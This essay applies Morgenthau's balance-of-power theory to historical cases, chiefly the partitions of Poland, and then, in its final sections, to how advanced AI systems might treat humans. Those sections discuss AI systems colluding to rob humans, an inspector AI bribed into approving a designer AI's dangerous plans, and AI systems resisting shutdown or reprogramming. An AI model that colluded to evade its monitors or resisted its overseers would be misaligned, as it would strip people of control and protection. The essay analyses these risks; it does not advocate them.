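Renaissance Italy came closer to the arrangement Morgenthau had in mind. Venice, Milan, Florence, Naples and the papacy shared a religion and a court culture, and were among the first governments to keep resident ambassadors in one another's capitals. In 1454 and 1455 they made peace and formed a league to preserve the territorial settlement.

On paper the league resembled what Little calls an associational balance, in which the great powers share responsibility for maintaining order, rather than an adversarial balance, in which each power tries to shift the distribution of strength in its own favour. *Reconceiving the balance of power* (2010), a review of Little's work, criticises him for not testing this distinction directly against the historical record. Such a test would be difficult because the same governments can behave in both ways, as they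 did in Italy.

In 1478 Pope Sixtus IV supported a plot to overthrow the Medici, the ruling family of Florence. The conspirators killed Giuliano de' Medici during mass in the cathedral but failed to take the city, and the pope and Naples then went to war with Florence. Four years later Venice began a war over Ferrara, and most of the other powers soon opposed it. But these wars were short, and none of the five powers lost its independence in them.

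The methods were much less restrained than the aims. In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau cites official Venetian records showing that the republic planned or attempted about two hundred assassinations to further its foreign policy between 1415 and 1525. The intended victims included two emperors, two kings of France and three sultans. Morgenthau used the figure to show that moral limits had since become stronger, because later governments would not ordinarily consider killing a foreign ruler. It also shows that a common religion did little to restrain Venice, since the emperors and the French kings were fellow Catholics.

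The league could not protect Italy from outside powers. In 1494 Ludovico Sforza, who governed Milan, encouraged Charles VIII of France to pursue a claim to Naples. French and Spanish armies fought over the peninsula on and off until 1559, and both Milan and Naples ended up under Spanish rule.

A defender of Morgenthau could fairly answer that a common culture is not yet a moral consensus, and China illustrates the difference. But Morgenthau's evidence for a European consensus consisted largely of shared manners, religion and education, which the Greeks and Italians also had. If a consensus counts as real only where the powers behaved moderately, no case could contradict his claim.

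### The Cold War

The Cold War is the most serious counterexample to the claim that restraint requires shared morality. In his 1948 book, Morgenthau thought the two remaining great powers had little room to manoeuvre. Each could either advance, probably into a collision, or retreat and let the other take ground it valued. He expected any war between them to be total, but he did not consider war inevitable, and he ended the book by arguing for a revival of traditional diplomacy.

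The Cold War supports much of the claim. The United States and the Soviet Union divided Europe into two blocs and denounced each other's political systems, and by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. They also supported opposite sides in wars elsewhere that killed millions of people. But they never fought an open war with each other. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea in the early 1950s, and both governments kept quiet about it because publicity would have made a wider war harder to avoid.

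The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in *The Long Peace* (1986) that the United States and the Soviet Union had gradually developed unwritten rules. They respected each other's spheres of influence, avoided direct military confrontation and treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. American politicians had spoken of liberating eastern Europe, for example, but the United States did not intervene when the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956.

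Some of the rules later became formal. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles within range of American cities, the two governments set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1972 they limited some of their missile forces and signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which forbade their warships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Communist and capitalist admirals could both follow this rule because it covered a particular act that neither wanted to mistake for the start of a war.

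The two governments also signed a statement of basic principles in 1972, in which they renounced efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. Within a few years each was accusing the other of breaking it, first over the Middle East and then over Angola. But their navies kept using the agreement on incidents at sea. The dispute over the basic principles fits Morgenthau's analysis of the Fourteen Points, since the rivals could agree on a general principle without agreeing on how it applied to particular cases. But the naval agreement shows that rivals can settle some particular cases without a common morality.

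Fear of nuclear war is the obvious explanation for most of this restraint. Morgenthau could therefore call the Cold War an exception, because each side could destroy the other even after losing the first battles, and the princes he wrote about faced no comparable threat. His theory would then be narrower, holding that rivals need a moral consensus unless each can be sure that it would be ruined by a war.

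The two powers may also have been lucky. During the missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 per cent in each year after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the two powers would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of reaching 1989 without one. Forty years without nuclear war therefore show that restraint is possible without a consensus, but that is too short a period to show that it is safe.

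### How often balances survive

All these arguments assume there is a balance to moderate. Kaufman and colleagues tested whether balances usually last, as Waltz's theory predicts. Scholars had developed and tested such theories almost entirely on modern Europe and the world its expansion created.

The project brought together specialists on eight cases:

- Assyria and the ancient Middle East, 900–600 BC
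- the Greek cities and Persia in the fifth century BC
- the eastern Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, around 200 BC
- Rome's constitution and its expansion
- India, about 600–232 BC
- China before the Qin conquest
- the Americas, 1400–1800
- East Asia, 1300–1900

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, also presented the research as a journal article.

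Kaufman and colleagues found that one power came to dominate "over and over again". They suggest that coalitions can fail because a state holds back or reacts too late, as C might in the example, and that a coalition against one dominant power can clear the way for another. Each victory also makes the next one easier when the conqueror can govern and tax its new territory efficiently.

Daniel Nexon reached a similar conclusion in a review of this and three other books. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he summarised his view that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weak version can be defended, but only by separating the claim that states sometimes balance from the prediction that a balance will result.

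These findings support Morgenthau's low opinion of the unaided balance and count against Waltz, but they do not show that a moral consensus was what was missing. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately left aside whether a balance brings peace or war, and two of their cases, China and Greece, had plenty of common culture. They do mention a hypothesis that would help Morgenthau, that Europe's balance lasted partly because Europeans approved of it.

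East Asia is the best case for the pacifying effect of a common culture, although it was not a balance of power. David Kang, who wrote the chapter on it, later counted only two large wars between China and its main neighbours, Korea, Vietnam and Japan, from 1368 to 1841. His count leaves out China's many wars with the nomads to the north. Korea and Vietnam had adopted Chinese writing and many Confucian ideas about government, and they usually accepted China's higher rank in return for control of their own affairs. Kang attributes the peace partly to these shared ideas, but China was also far stronger than any of its neighbours.

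The table sets these cases side by side. "Members" are the leading powers only.

| System | Shared culture | Restraint toward members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, the Hittites and their rivals, c. 1400–1200 BC | Low | Some, after earlier wars | Hittite empire collapsed, c. 1180 BC |
| Greek cities, 479–338 BC | High | Mixed | Macedonian domination |
| China, c. 475–221 BC | High | Little | Conquest by Qin |
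| Italy, 1454–1494 | High | Some in aims, little in methods | Foreign invasion |
| East Asia, 1368–1841 | High, except among the nomads | Considerable | Long Chinese predominance |
| Cold War, 1947–1989 | Low | No open war, but a large arms race | Peaceful end, then Soviet collapse |

Several of these codings are open to dispute. Writers in the eastern Chinese kingdoms often described Qin as half-barbarian, so the culture may have been less uniform than it now looks. Italy's short wars may owe more to the cost of hired soldiers than to moderate aims. Japan had mostly dropped out of formal tribute relations with China by the mid-sixteenth century, so its later peace with China is harder to attribute to a shared order. The Cold War entry matters most for Morgenthau's claim. One could argue that "low" understates what the two sides shared, since Marxism and liberalism both came out of European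 thought and both governments had signed the United Nations Charter. But people in both countries would have needed a very broad idea of moral consensus to believe they had one.

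## Did the consensus protect those outside it?

The comparison so far has covered only how the leading powers treated one another. In 1772 three of them agreed to annex land that held about a third of Poland's people, and they did so without fighting each other.

Poland had close ties to these powers and shared much of their culture, so if a common culture protected states, it should have been about as safe as any. The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was a Christian monarchy, larger than France, whose nobles had much the same education as nobles elsewhere. Its king, Stanisław August Poniatowski, had been the lover of Catherine II of Russia before she helped him gain the throne. One of Maria Theresa's daughters had married a son of the previous Polish king. A Polish army had helped save Vienna from the Ottomans in 1683.

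But Poland was no longer a power. A single deputy could block its parliament, and Russia largely controlled its politics. It therefore counts here as an outsider to the balance of power, though it belonged to the shared culture.

### How the powers divided Poland

The crisis began with a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire that started in 1768. Russia was winning, and Austria considered fighting to keep Russian troops away from the lower Danube. Frederick II of Prussia was Russia's ally, so an Austro-Russian war might have dragged him in while his army and treasury were still weak from the previous war. He encouraged Russia to take land from Poland instead of the Ottomans, and to let Austria and Prussia take some too. In an extract from his memoirs published by Fordham University, Frederick wrote that one would have had to be "inept or stupidly dull" not to profit from such a chance.

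The three governments signed their treaty in August 1772 and took the following shares.

| Power | Land (square km) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 83,000 | 2,650,000 |
| Russia | 92,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Prussia | 36,000 | 580,000 |

This was an example of compensation, in which a power that gains territory lets its rivals gain something of similar value so that nobody's relative position changes. Morgenthau listed it among the ordinary methods of the balance of power. He traced its open recognition to the Treaty of Utrecht, which divided most of Spain's possessions between the Habsburgs and the Bourbons. He also quoted an agreement of 1772 in which Austria and Russia promised that their shares of Poland would be completely equal.

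The shares in the table are unequal in both land and people because governments also considered soil quality and a province's location. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it joined East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom and gave Frederick control of more than 80 per cent of Poland's foreign trade. The Congress of Vienna later tried to make such bargains more exact by appointing a statistical commission to count the inhabitants of the territories on offer.

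Maria Theresa objected that the partition was unjust but signed anyway. Her chancellor, Wenzel Anton von Kaunitz, considered Austria's share ample. This counts against Morgenthau's account of how morality works, because a ruler felt the disgust he describes at a proposed act and it made no difference.

Compensation helps to explain why. In the earlier example, A, B and C have 40, 30 and 30 divisions, and their neighbour D has 6. If B refuses on principle to join in dividing D, A and C can take three divisions each. B then falls behind C, its former equal, and D disappears anyway. A scruple that only one power holds weakens that power without protecting the victim. Austria's scruple could have saved Poland only if Prussia or Russia had shared it, or if Austria had been willing to fight.

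The partitioning powers did observe some legal formalities. They wanted the Polish parliament to cede the land by treaty, so they occupied Warsaw, bribed deputies, and let the Russian ambassador threaten to destroy the city. Fewer than half the usual number of deputies came, and in September 1773 a parliamentary committee signed the treaty. The powers still followed the rule that a transfer of territory needs the owner's signature, but the rule no longer protected the owner.

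King Stanisław appealed to western Europe for help, but no government sent any. The historian Jerzy Lukowski writes that the partition alarmed Europe's weaker states in a new way, but that many observers thought the Poles had only themselves to blame. Both reactions appeared in London. *The Annual Register (Edmund BURKE ?)* follows the coverage in a British yearbook whose articles on Poland may have been Burke's. Before 1772 the yearbook claimed that Poles would prefer even a foreign yoke to the disorder they lived in. Afterwards it condemned the partition as "the first great breach in the modern political system of Europe". By 1774, however, it had pronounced Poland "irretrievably ruined as a state", and it hardly returned to the subject for almost twenty years. The condemnation was probably sincere, but it had no consequences for the three powers.

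Russia and Prussia took more of Poland in 1793. Prussia claimed its share partly as compensation for the cost of fighting revolutionary France, a war in which Poland had no part. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left.

### Why Morgenthau's first period ends in 1772

Morgenthau thought the consensus was weak or missing in the period that began with the partitions of Poland and ended with the Napoleonic Wars, and that the balance could then secure neither stability nor the independence of states. Starting the period with the partitions fits his theory well, since he believed the powers had tacitly agreed that the system and its members would survive their quarrels. Governments that agreed to erase a large kingdom no longer held that belief, or no longer applied it to every state.

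Restraint among the members of the consensus worked very well in 1772. Austria and Russia avoided a war, and each of the three powers limited its gains to avoid frightening the others. Someone who cared only about relations among the strong would have to count the partition of Poland as a success. Morgenthau treated it as the breakdown of the consensus, which assumes that the consensus had covered Poland until then. It may have, or the powers may not have had such a convenient opportunity before. Compensation had been an acknowledged practice for almost sixty years, and nobody had needed to give up an old morality to use it.

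His second period raises the same doubt. The consensus he dated from 1815 began with a settlement that kept Poland divided among the same three states. If destroying Poland ended one moral consensus, it is strange that the next could exist while Poland was still divided.

### The colonial frontier

Later in *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau gave a further reason for the old moderation. States wanted territory, and they could take it in much of Africa, the Americas and Asia at less risk than from a powerful neighbour, so the powers seldom had to put their whole strength into struggles with one another. Britain expanded overseas and could stay out of many continental quarrels. The United States and Russia spent long periods expanding across their own continents. He thought eighteenth-century France showed that expansion in Europe competed with expansion overseas, because it paid less attention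 to colonies when it was attacking the European balance of power and more when it was not.

These regions, which Morgenthau called "politically empty spaces", were full of people, many of whom had governments. They were empty only in that no member of the balance yet held them.

Some statesmen deliberately used the frontier to ease tensions in Europe. In 1879 Bismarck encouraged France to take Tunisia, hoping that it would think less about the provinces Germany had annexed in 1871, and France occupied the country two years later. In 1911 France and Germany came close to war over Morocco, but they settled the crisis when Germany accepted French control there in return for about 275,000 square kilometres of French territory in central Africa, an area half the size of Germany. Neither government asked the inhabitants of either place. Morgenthau wrote that when Britain, France and Italy divided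 Ethiopia into spheres of influence in 1906, they followed the model of the partitions of Poland.

The colonial frontier sometimes raised tension between the powers instead of easing it. Fighting between British and French colonists in the Ohio valley in 1754 helped to start a world war, and Britain and France nearly fought over the upper Nile in 1898. France's occupation of Tunisia in 1881 angered Italy, which joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance the next year. The eighteenth century also had a huge colonial frontier and many wars, so the frontier alone cannot explain the long peace. Still, the powers found it easier to compromise over land in Africa than over Alsace, and such compromises settled several disputes between 1880 and 1911.

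To the extent that Morgenthau was right, members showed one another restraint partly because they could take territory from outsiders instead. This explanation competes with his own theory of moral consensus, because a government that leaves its neighbour's province alone because it can get a larger one in Africa is not showing much moral restraint. Morgenthau thought that by the middle of the twentieth century, at least one major power cared about any territory that was left to divide, and this was one of his reasons for expecting the new balance to be more dangerous.

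### The standard of civilization

In the nineteenth century, European lawyers developed what scholars now call the standard of civilization to decide who was entitled to the treatment European governments gave one another. The Scottish jurist James Lorimer set out a blunt version in *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883). He sorted humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, and gave full recognition only to the civilised. He gave partial recognition to the barbarous, among whom he put the Ottoman Empire, and granted the savage only what was due to any human being.

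In *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984), Gerrit Gong reconstructed what a country had to do to qualify:

- protect life, property, trade and religion, above all for foreigners
- have an organised government able to defend the country
- follow international law, including the laws of war, and keep courts with published laws
- maintain permanent diplomatic relations
- give up customs that Europeans thought uncivilised, such as polygamy and slavery

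Japan's experience shows how the standard worked. Under treaties that Japan signed with the United States and four European powers in 1858, foreigners accused of crimes in Japan were tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese judges, and Japan lost the power to set its own tariffs. The Japanese government spent decades adopting a constitution and European-style legal codes, largely to get rid of these terms. Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its consular courts five years later. Within days Japan was fighting China, and its victory greatly raised its standing. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō wrote in 1906 that Westerners had thought his country barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and civilised once it began killing on a large scale in Manchuria.

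It is therefore unclear from this case whether Japan met the standard by reform, by force, or by both. Membership did not make Japan gentler toward outsiders. It had already imposed an unequal treaty of its own on Korea, and it annexed the country in 1910.

The standard also affected how the powers fought. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates agreed that bullets that expand in the body cause inhumane wounds, and they adopted a declaration against them. It bound the signatories only in wars with one another, so their governments could still use the bullets in colonial wars. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, had defended the bullets by arguing that a civilised soldier stops when he is hit, while a "savage" keeps charging.

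Five years later the gap became much wider. Morgenthau thought that French governments had never considered destroying Germany's population. In October 1904 the German general Lothar von Trotha, fighting a revolt in South West Africa, now Namibia, ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man found inside the colony and to drive out the women and children. Most of the Herero people died, many of them from thirst in the desert. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, got the order withdrawn that December, arguing that it was unchristian and would damage Germany's reputation among civilised nations. The consensus therefore did protect the Herero a little, through a minister who worried about the opinion of other Europeans, but only after most of the killing. The army then put the survivors in camps, where thousands more died.

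In *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), Edward Keene argued that there were two international orders, so on his account people outside the European consensus lived under different rules rather than none. Inside Europe, states tolerated one another's religions and forms of government and treated each other as equally sovereign. Outside it, Europeans claimed a duty to promote civilization and divided up the powers of government so that they could exercise some of them over other peoples. Keene criticises Hedley Bull for describing the European order as if it were the only one.

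Keene's distinction matters because colonial officials often spoke of their moral duties to the people they ruled, and some meant it. A standard can include duties to outsiders and still authorise others to control them. It protects outsiders only if the powers treat harm to them as wrong, even when that harm results from efforts to improve them.

### The survival of small states

The record within Europe is better and gives some support to the idea that a shared morality can protect the weak. Morgenthau quoted the historian Alfred Cobban, who thought that Europe's small states had survived because people generally considered it unjustifiable to destroy one. On this view, rivalry among their neighbours was not the only thing that kept small states independent.

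There is evidence that the consensus protected weak states. Few independent European states disappeared between 1648 and 1772, although many were too weak to defend themselves. The alarm that Lukowski describes also makes most sense if the weaker states had believed they were fairly safe and then learned otherwise. San Marino, a tiny republic, survived the unification of Italy in 1861, although Italian territory surrounded it and no rival power could easily have come to its rescue.

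Morgenthau, however, explained the independence of small states without appealing to morality. He attributed it to the balance of power, to one strong protector, or to their having little that a conqueror would want. San Marino fits the last explanation as well as it fits Cobban's.

The period from 1795 to 1815 also counts against Cobban's claim. In 1797 France and Austria divided the Venetian Republic, which had been independent for about a thousand years. In 1803 German princes who had lost land to France received land taken from weaker neighbours as compensation, and more than a hundred church territories, free cities and other small states lost their independence. The Congress of Vienna did not restore Venice or most of these small states. If the powers of 1815 had believed that destroying a state was wrong, some of them should have called for restoring them, but they found it useful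 to have fewer states.

Survival did not guarantee freedom of action, either. *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System* quotes Dominique de Pradt, a retired French archbishop who complained in 1819 that England and Russia had grown strong enough to reduce other states to "absolute vassalage". He was exaggerating, at least about France, which sent its army into Spain in 1823 over British objections. The phrase was closer to the truth for Naples, where an Austrian army had overturned a constitution in 1821.

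Cobban's claim therefore seems partly right for 1648 to 1772 and weaker later. The belief that states should not be destroyed probably made it harder to destroy one, because a government had to find a pretext and accomplices, as Poland's neighbours did.

### The declaration against the slave trade

The Congress of Vienna also produced the clearest example of the powers applying a moral standard to people far outside their circle. On 8 February 1815, the five great powers, together with Portugal, Spain and Sweden, declared that the slave trade was "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality".

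Castlereagh had pressed for the declaration, although he was no enthusiast. Britain had abolished its own slave trade in 1807. When the first peace with France let France continue its trade for another five years, hundreds of thousands of British people signed petitions in protest, and the government could not ignore them.

The declaration let each government decide when to end its own slave trade, and it did not call for abolishing slavery itself. The signatories agreed on the principle but put off applying it where they would have to give something up, a weakness Morgenthau later found in the Fourteen Points. Traders carried more than two million Africans across the Atlantic after 1815, mostly to Brazil and Cuba.

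A long series of separate treaties, together with the British navy, changed the slave trade. Britain paid Portugal and Spain for promises to restrict the trade, and persuaded many governments to let its warships search suspected slavers. The navy freed roughly 150,000 people over about sixty years. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon closed the trade. The declaration helped British diplomats mainly because they could cite a statement that other governments had already signed.

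Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is hard to explain by self-interest. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that it cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for six decades, including losses to its sugar colonies. They attribute the campaign to religious reformers and their influence in Parliament, not to any agreement among the powers. One power with a strong conviction can evidently help outsiders without a consensus.

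The United States refused until 1862 to let British officers search its ships, so slavers flew the American flag to avoid being searched. Any government that did not act on the shared standard against the slave trade gave traders a way around it.

Britain also used the standard to justify force and annexation. It bombarded Lagos in 1851 and annexed it in 1861, both times citing the suppression of the slave trade as a reason. Britain protected the people of Lagos from the slave trade but then took away their independence, much as one would expect from Keene's account.

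### Sharing a standard and being covered by it

The content of the powers' standard protects outsiders, although resembling the powers may make an outsider more likely to be included. Poles shared the religion and manners of the powers that partitioned Poland, but this did not save them. The Africans whom the navy freed shared very little with the members of the British Parliament and had no part in writing the declaration, but its standard concerned what others could do to them.

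Outsiders are therefore safe only if the powers share a moral standard and that standard covers outsiders. If some powers don't share it, they will take what the others leave, as Prussia and Russia could have done if Austria had refused its part of Poland. If it doesn't cover outsiders, the powers can all obey it and still divide a neighbour, or use methods on the Herero that they would not consider using on the French. Morgenthau's princes shared a standard fairly often, but it covered only some small Christian states, and only some of the time.

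Even both together may not be enough, because outsiders cannot punish a power that breaks its word. One of the members has to be willing to take on the burden of enforcing the standard, and after 1815 only Britain did so for long.

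## How would the argument carry over to AI systems?

If AI systems became much stronger than people, people might be as vulnerable to them as Poland once was to its neighbours. For now, people own the computers that AI systems run on and can usually switch the systems off, so people are not yet outsiders.

Morgenthau wrote about states, and applying his argument to AI systems takes it well beyond anything he claimed. It would need five premises:

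1. Several AI systems check one another, so that none can dominate the rest.
2. The systems share standards of conduct.
3. Those standards cover humans as well as other AI systems.
4. The standards govern what the systems do as well as what they write.
5. The standards last as the systems change and new ones replace them.

If all five are true, the systems should restrain themselves toward one another and toward humans. If one is false, that may weaken one kind of restraint more than the other.

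| False premise | Restraint among the systems | Restraint toward humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual checking | One system can do as it likes with the rest | Depends on that system's own standards |
| 2. Shared standards | May still come from fear | Only as strong as the least scrupulous system allows |
| 3. Coverage of humans | Unaffected | Depends on rivalry or on humans being useful |
| 4. Effect on action | Comes only from fear and interest | Comes only from fear and interest |
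| 5. Durability | Lasts until the standards change | Lasts until the standards change |

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because, as in the partition of Poland, nothing goes wrong among the strong when it is false.

Premise 1 is harder to judge for AI systems than for states. The great powers of 1815 were easy to count, but a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and copies that pursue the same goals may amount to a single power. A balance may also never form. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for advanced AI, warns that a large strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. People would then depend entirely on the standards of whichever system had the advantage.

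### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three equally strong AI systems and one of them could gain 10 by taking what humans hold. It has a scruple against doing so, and would give up 2 to avoid it. Humans have a 10 per cent chance of inflicting a loss of 10 on it, which is an expected loss of 1. The other systems might punish it too. It refrains if the value of its scruple and the expected penalties add up to more than 10.

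If the other systems would punish the theft with probability 0.6, and the system would lose 20 if punished, the expected penalty is 12. This brings the total to 15, so the system refrains. It would refrain even if it had no scruple and humans were helpless, because the expected penalty from the other systems is by itself more than the 10 it would gain.

If the others would not punish it, the total falls to 3 and the system takes everything.

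The others might also join in the theft. Each system then gains a third of 10, or about 3.3, and nobody is left to punish them. If each has the same scruple and faces the same risk from humans, these subtract 3 from its gain, and all three go ahead.

A scruple of 3 instead of 2 would keep a system from joining the shared theft, but it would be far too small to prevent a theft by one system alone. All three systems would also need it. If only one refuses, the other two each gain 5 and lose 3, and humans still lose everything unless the system that refuses is also willing to fight for them.

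Scruples and human resistance make punishment more effective. They lower the chance of punishment at which a single thief breaks even from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. But the other systems still need a reason to punish. They may fear that the thief will use its gains against them, as C fears A in the example of the three states, but an equal share of the gains would remove that fear as well as punishment would.

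### Would the other systems punish the theft or share in it?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal, the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a world with twenty superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, each with different goals. He thinks the obvious result is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans cannot reason reliably about the systems' code and so cannot take part in their agreements.

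Yudkowsky then explains how this could defeat a plan to use one AI system to check another. Suppose one system designs microscopic machines and another inspects the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, and the inspector secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs. If the inspector can verify the commitment by examining how the designer reasons, it gains more by approving the design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky adds a simpler version in which the design contains the code for a new superintelligence, and the inspector can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two systems.

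This is the method of compensation that the powers used on Poland, but with a better guarantee. The three courts divided the country even though they could not verify one another's intentions. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore doesn't require perfect verification, as long as the systems trust one another enough to split a gain.

Verification may also be harder than his example suggests. In the same list, Yudkowsky stresses that nobody knows what goes on inside the enormous arrays of numbers that make up current systems. A more capable AI system might be able to read another, but he does not show that it could. If it couldn't, each partner in the theft would have to worry about the others cheating.

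Humans might still try to play the systems off against one another. A comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares this to a developing country's leader trying to exploit the rivalry between two industrial nations. The two nations understand each other better than the leader understands either, and they see through the scheme. Weak countries have sometimes done better. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies, although it gave up territory to both. But Siamese ministers could understand what British and French diplomats were doing, whereas Yudkowsky doubts that humans could follow the dealings of superintelligences.

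David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, is much more hopeful about rivalry. In his 2023 Wired essay *Give Every AI a Soul*, he proposed giving AI systems incentives to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity and a physical home. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he also called for rewarding systems, perhaps with memory or processing power, for exposing their rivals' faults. Systems that grew while behaving well could reproduce, but they would have to split into smaller ones to keep competition fair.

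Such rewards might not have to be large. In the illustration, each system that joins the shared theft gains only about 0.3, so a reward of 1 for reporting the plan would break it up. A system with no scruple, facing helpless humans, would need a reward of more than 3.3. In both cases humans must control the reward, because once the systems can seize the memory and processors for themselves, the reward is part of what they can steal.

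In an article for Reason, Brin (2024) compared his proposal for rivalry among AI systems to the way people already set lawyers against one another. But lawyers argue before a court that neither side controls, and a lawyer who shares the client's money with the other side can go to prison. Brin accepts that competition needs rules and referees. In *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, he also says that rules against oppression never worked well until former serfs, slaves and subjects had the means to hold the powerful to account. If he is right, the weak became safer by gaining power of their own, which rivalry among AI systems would not by itself give to humans.

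### Knowing human values and holding them

Brin (2026) prefers competition partly because he doubts that anyone can teach AI systems to be good. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, he dismisses hopes of "teaching ethical values" to systems that find innumerable counterexamples in their training data. Human writing contains a great deal of cruelty and deceit, but people also write to condemn them, so a system can learn from this writing what people value even when they fail to live up to it.

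In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more detailed case that systems could learn human values without anyone designing them to. He began with systems that learn to predict data. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but no part of it would represent a tree as a single thing. Yet neural networks that learn to predict often have a simple internal signal for "tree". Wentworth thinks this is because the concept leaves out the exact position of every molecule and keeps the information relevant to things far away, which makes it useful to any system with limited capacity.

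He thought human values were probably similar. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent those values in a simple form.

The system must also learn to act on those values. Developers train it on some imperfect measure of what people want, such as ratings of its answers. Wentworth hoped the system would score well by using the model of human values it already had. The data would have to be good enough to make that model useful, but too poor for the system to work out exactly how people produced the ratings and aim for high ratings instead. He was not sure that such data could exist. Assuming the system had already learned a simple model of human values, he gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, and the whole path about 10 per cent.

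These figures are Wentworth's judgement, not experimental results, and they predate today's AI assistants. The gap between them still matters for the argument, because he thought a system would probably learn human values but probably would not end up pursuing them.

*AGI Ruin* argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs more reliably than its wrong goals. A false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, which training corrects, but nothing corrects a wrong goal if the system behaves well in every case the developers test. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which selected humans strictly for passing on their genes and still produced people who use contraception. On this view, capable systems should come to agree about the facts, including what humans value, and still differ in what they pursue.

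In the illustration, a system that knows human values but does not hold them has a scruple of zero. Its knowledge may even make it more dangerous, much as Hitler's understanding of self-determination helped him use the principle against Britain and France in 1938.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether advanced AI systems will think in concepts that people could recognise, and much less about how rivalry among those systems would affect humans. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes a future in which people have "basically-zero bargaining power" except to the extent that the systems are aligned with human interests.

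Systems could also hold human values and still fail to care about humans. The researcher Katja Grace explains in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that two people can share a value in the sense that each wants the same thing for himself. Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he and his rival Charles V were in perfect agreement, because they both wanted Milan. If AI systems learned from human writing to value their own survival and freedom, they would share those values with people, but this would not make humans safer. Premise 3 requires the systems to value human survival and freedom.

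Kissinger addressed this problem more directly in his last book, *Genesis*, published posthumously in 2024. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. They hoped that AI systems could absorb the unwritten norms people live by as well as formal rules, and they proposed a definition of human dignity to guide the systems. Their approach is closer to Morgenthau's moral consensus than to the legitimacy Kissinger described in *A World Restored*.

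### Sharing a law instead of values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future machines. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he wrote that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most chose weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop that month, two dozen experts would accept very capable robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper and where the law kept others from robbing them, rather than choose one by reading surveys of its people's values.

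Hanson made the same argument about machines. While robots are not much more capable than people, people should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, because such robots will make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be more like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. They will have few skills to offer and will need the robots to respect their property. He thought people could be safe for a long time if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people.

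This is close to Kissinger's idea of legitimacy, since both require an agreed framework but not shared values. But Kissinger's legitimacy depends only on the major powers, and Hanson's pensioners are not a power. Their safety depends on a single law that covers both them and the AI systems, unlike the separate rules that European governments applied overseas.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Grace examines whether the systems would have a reason to keep such a law. She sets out a calculation like the one in the illustration, in which an AI system takes a human's property if it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the human might produce with it. But she argues that this wrongly assumes one AI system and one human, when there would be many of each. Law works because the members of a large group commit to defending whoever is under attack, and anyone who breaks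 the commitment risks punishment by the rest. A majority could still agree to rob a minority, but a majority is hard to organise in secret, and its members would have to worry that one successful robbery would encourage another in which they might be the victims.

Neither of these reasons depends on human kindness. The illustration can also include the fear of being next. If each of the three systems thinks that joining the theft gives it a 10 per cent chance of later losing 30, its expected costs rise by 3, to 6. That is more than its share of about 3.3, so the theft doesn't happen.

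Grace also saw that this protection could fail if everyone can see a clear line between humans and AI systems. The systems may then treat robbing humans as a special case that threatens none of them, so they no longer fear being next and costs fall back to 3. A clear line also makes it easier for each system to expect the others to join in. She therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human–robot combinations, trade and friendship across the divide, and one set of laws for everybody. Having many powerful systems would also help, since three can organise a robbery more easily than millions can.

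The partition of Poland supports her on the last point but offers less hope that fear of precedent will restrain the powerful, because the three powers that carried it out had little reason to fear being next.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a more detailed legal framework. They assume that advanced AI systems will have goals people don't want. Under current law, AI systems are property. A company has reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system has reason to resist. Each side therefore does best by striking first, even though a fight would greatly harm both.

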